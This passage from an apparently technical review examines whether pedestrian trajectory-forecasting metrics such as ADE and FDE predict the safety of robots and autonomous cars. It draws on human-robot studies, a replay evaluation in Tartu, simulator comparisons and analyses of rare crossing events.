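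The scoring may also explain this. The paper's plots show the error of the closest of the 20 samples, and the table appears to use the same measure. The robot could not know which sample was closest, so it chose the movement with the lowest average cost over all 20. With one sample each, Social GAN was less accurate than constant velocity in two of the three situations. Much of its lead may therefore have come from having 20 attempts, which would not necessarily help the planner.

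The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful improvement. With 20 runs per forecaster, a difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, or about 1.3 with 10 runs. Runs with lower errors tended to be safer and faster, but the results varied widely. People also said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with Social GAN.

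A larger study reached a similar conclusion. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance in Constrained Spaces*, asked 80 people to build towers from blocks, two at a time, while a robot moved between their tables in a 3.5-metre square. Half the sessions took place in Michigan with a 25-kilogram robot and half in Toulouse with a 227-kilogram one. Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot:

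- one that ignored people
- one that assumed they would stand still
- one that used constant velocity
- one that used the Human Scene Transformer, a network trained on ZARA1
- one that used CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and robots will make room for each other.

The forecasts used the same timing as the ETH/UCY benchmark. ADE ranged from 1.15 to 1.51 metres in Michigan and from 0.93 to 1.25 metres in Toulouse, and constant velocity was the most accurate at both sites. When errors were lower, people walked more smoothly, but they and the robot together completed fewer tasks. Errors had no significant relationship with people's discomfort or reported effort. The robot that ignored people got the most done, but people found it more uncomfortable than the one using the Human Scene Transformer.

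Stratton and colleagues explain the weak relationship by noting that forecasts with the same ADE can contain very different errors. One forecast might put a person half a metre ahead of their actual position throughout, and another half a metre behind. Both have an ADE of half a metre, but the forecast that lags behind may lead the robot to try to pass in front of the person and block their way, while the other may only make it wait unnecessarily. When Stratton and colleagues grouped forecasts by ADE, the errors in speed and direction still varied widely within each group.

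Their results also suggest that the dynamics gap affects real people. CoHAN's ADE was 0.95 metres in Toulouse and 1.51 in Michigan, a much larger difference than for any other forecaster. In Michigan, people on average moved towards a collision with the small robot, contrary to CoHAN's assumption that they would cooperate. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the heavier robot in Toulouse was harder to ignore, but the two groups also differed in age and country. If they are right, the same forecaster could be less accurate in a delivery robot than in a lorry.

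Neither robot study measured injuries or serious collisions, and the Michigan and Toulouse robots moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. A car at 50 km/h moves at about 46 times that speed, so it has much less time to correct a mistake.

### Forecasts inside a car's software

The 2024 study *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* tested forecasting models on 18 selected recordings, 4 hours and 15 minutes in total, from a lidar-equipped Lexus in Tartu, Estonia. The study replayed the sensor data through a complete driving system, which had to detect and track each pedestrian before it could make a forecast. The models were trained on ETH/UCY or the Stanford drone recordings and had to update every forecast within 0.4 seconds on a laptop.

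The table compares each model's ADE in Tartu with its published ETH/UCY scores. All values are in metres. Where a model predicts more than one path, the table gives the error of the closest one.

| Model | ETH/UCY, best of 20 | Tartu, 1 path | Tartu, best of 5 | Tartu, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.52 (1 path) | 1.61 | – | – |
| PECNet | 0.29 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SGNet | 0.18 | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
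| GATraj | 0.17 | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE | – | 2.59 | 1.91 | too slow |

The constant-velocity model had three times its error on ETH/UCY. It needs no training, so unfamiliar training data cannot explain the increase. Noisier tracks and less regular walking are more likely causes. The study also calculated errors differently, averaging over repeated forecasts for each person.

The ranking depended on how many paths each model could submit. With five or ten, GATraj was best, followed by SGNet and PECNet, as on ETH/UCY. With one path, the order reversed, and constant velocity beat all four learned models. But GATraj and SGNet were almost level with one path, and small differences are unreliable. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* reports that across 20 runs of one scene, varying delays between parts of the software gave the ADE a standard deviation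 of 0.04 to 0.07 metres.

The car also often detected people only when they were already close, so it had fewer than the usual eight past positions for them. With two positions instead of eight, the best-of-5 error rose from 1.13 to 1.28 metres for GATraj and from 1.64 to 2.04 for PECNet. The standard benchmark would not show this increase, because it leaves out anyone with fewer than eight past positions.

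These results show how well the models forecast in a working system, but not how safely the car drove. The planner responded to the forecasts, but the pedestrians were recordings and could not react to the car. The study's measure is called "dynamic" ADE, after Tran and colleagues, although a replay cannot include the dynamics gap.

### A comparison of planned paths

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) examines systems that plan the car's own path. Its displacement error is the distance between the planned path and the reference path in the test data, so this error does not measure the accuracy of pedestrian forecasts.

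They collected published results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves the score for that route. They compared it with two open-loop scores, in which other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does:

- Displacement error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven systems (p = 0.43). Recalculating it from the seven pairs of values they list gives about −0.14. Neither figure is statistically significant.
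- The NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems (p = 0.002). NAVSIM simulates the car following its planned path for 4 seconds and checks for collisions, leaving the road, near misses, discomfort and lack of progress.

The two correlations use different versions of the driving score and mostly different systems, with only three in common. Displacement error ranks those three in reverse order and NAVSIM ranks them correctly. This supports the conclusion, but three systems are very little evidence.

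A measure can also correlate highly with the driving score without predicting safety. NAVSIM's progress measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while its collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision result of the eight systems but came fifth in the driving score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. A manufacturer that cared most about pedestrian safety might still prefer SafeDrive.

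For pedestrian forecasting, the comparison suggests only that scores based on a path's consequences can be more informative than distance from a recorded path. Wang and colleagues also cite Waymo research that supports ordinary open-loop scores. Closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop loss improved among models with the same basic design, but this relationship did not hold across different designs. Open-loop scores may therefore be more useful for improving one model than for ranking different designs in a benchmark.

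### Simulated people and simple planners

Simulated pedestrians can make bad driving look safe. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which simulated people used ORCA, a common collision-avoidance rule. A robot that made no attempt to avoid anyone was safer than one that also used ORCA, because the simulated people moved out of its way so readily.

A simulator can also change which forecaster looks more accurate. In Poddar and colleagues' simulation, the constant-velocity model had lower errors than Social GAN, probably because pedestrians simulated with ORCA often walk in perfectly straight lines. With real pedestrians, Social GAN with 20 samples had the lower errors.

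Tran and colleagues checked their simulator by comparing all ten models' errors on simulated traffic with their errors on Argoverse, a set of real driving recordings. The real errors accounted for 78% to 86% of the variation in the simulated ones. This suggests that models with larger errors on real traffic also tend to have larger errors in the simulator, but the comparison doesn't test whether simulated people respond to a car as real people would.

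*Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2021) used a design that could help separate these effects. A simulated robot moved through the five ETH/UCY scenes twice, once among people who repeated their recorded paths and once among simulated pedestrians controlled by ORCA, with the same starting points and destinations. Any difference between the two versions would reflect both the pedestrians' reactions to the robot and the change from real to simulated walking. A third version that replayed prerecorded ORCA paths would isolate the effect of the reactions.

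The planners also limit the conclusions. If a planner uses only the most likely path, better estimates of the other paths cannot help it. For example, it would respond to a pedestrian at the kerb in the same way whether the forecast chance of crossing was 40% or 5%.

RVO treats each forecast as certain. DESPOT allows for uncertainty, but Tran and colleagues added the same kind of random noise to every model's forecasts instead of using the models' own probabilities. Stratton and colleagues took a single sample from the most likely mode of the Human Scene Transformer. Only Poddar and colleagues' robot planned with the full spread of a model's samples. These experiments therefore give little evidence on whether better probabilities make a vehicle safer.

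### Accuracy in rare encounters

Accuracy can be important even when average error correlates only weakly with driving performance, because it may matter mostly in a few encounters that barely affect the average. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 pedestrians step into the road, and the current model misses their final positions by 4 metres. Model A slightly improves the forecasts for the other 990, while model B improves only the forecasts for those 10.

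| | FDE for the 990 who keep walking | FDE for the 10 who step out | Average FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.50 m | 4.00 m | 0.535 m |
| Model A | 0.45 m | 4.00 m | 0.486 m |
| Model B | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 0.505 m |

Model A has the better average, but model B is the one that might prevent a collision. A 5-centimetre improvement for people on the pavement would rarely change what the car does.

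The available data make this problem worse. *SSTP* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that large driving datasets contain mostly ordinary scenes with light or moderate traffic and too few dense or safety-critical ones, so models trained on them perform poorly in dense traffic. According to *DeepUrban* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026), pedestrians and other vulnerable road users make up only 10% of Waymo's forecasting dataset and 3% of Lyft's. They make up 95% of DeepUrban's own drone recordings, which include a busy Munich junction where people often cross away from the crossings.

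In McAllister and colleagues' simulated crossings, a large enough improvement in accuracy, which included the rare crossings, made the car safer. The car had 11 collisions when it used the model trained on ordinary NLL but only 2 when it used the simulator's true probabilities, which also had a lower ADE.

In Poddar and colleagues' test with a person who suddenly turned back, more accurate forecasts brought no clear benefit, but 10 runs per forecaster are too few to rule one out. Even if a robot touched nobody in all 120 of their runs, its true collision rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Researchers would need about 47,000 encounters with each forecaster to have an 80% chance of detecting that a better one had halved the collision rate from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 2,000. They could run that many in simulation but not in a laboratory, so laboratory tests, though more realistic, are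 less able to detect rare failures.

### Where the choice of metric changed a safety result

The clearest example is an experiment by McAllister and colleagues. Compared with ordinary training, giving more weight to pedestrians who affected the car's plan cut collisions from 11 to 1 but made ADE slightly worse. Choosing between the two models by ADE would have meant picking the one with 11 collisions. The result comes from one simulator and one planner, but the experiment involved pedestrians and measured collisions directly.

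Selzer and Flohr found a similar conflict by scoring forecasts alone, without having a car drive. They trained the same forecasting model on increasing amounts of data from the Munich junction. Going from a quarter of the data to all of it reduced the pedestrian ADE from 0.34 to 0.25 metres, but the collision score, which counts forecast paths that come too close to each other, rose from 0.20% to 0.30%. For vehicles, both scores improved. The rise for pedestrians may be chance, because their collision score went up and down as data was added and was measured on only 63 test scenes.

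Tran and colleagues found that the choice of metric can reverse a conclusion about driving. With the DESPOT planner, the car appeared to drive better with less accurate forecasters if error was measured on recordings, but worse if it was measured during the drives themselves. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the driving score included speed and comfort, which weakens the result as evidence about safety.

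Only argument so far links the scores that assess a whole forecast to safety. A planner that slows down when a pedestrian's probability of crossing exceeds 10% should make better decisions with calibrated probabilities, and one that has to pass two pedestrians, whether a couple or strangers, should benefit from joint forecasts. None of the vehicle and robot experiments described here compared forecasters that had similar displacement errors but differed in calibration, energy score or joint error, so they cannot show whether choosing a model by one of those scores would have prevented a collision.
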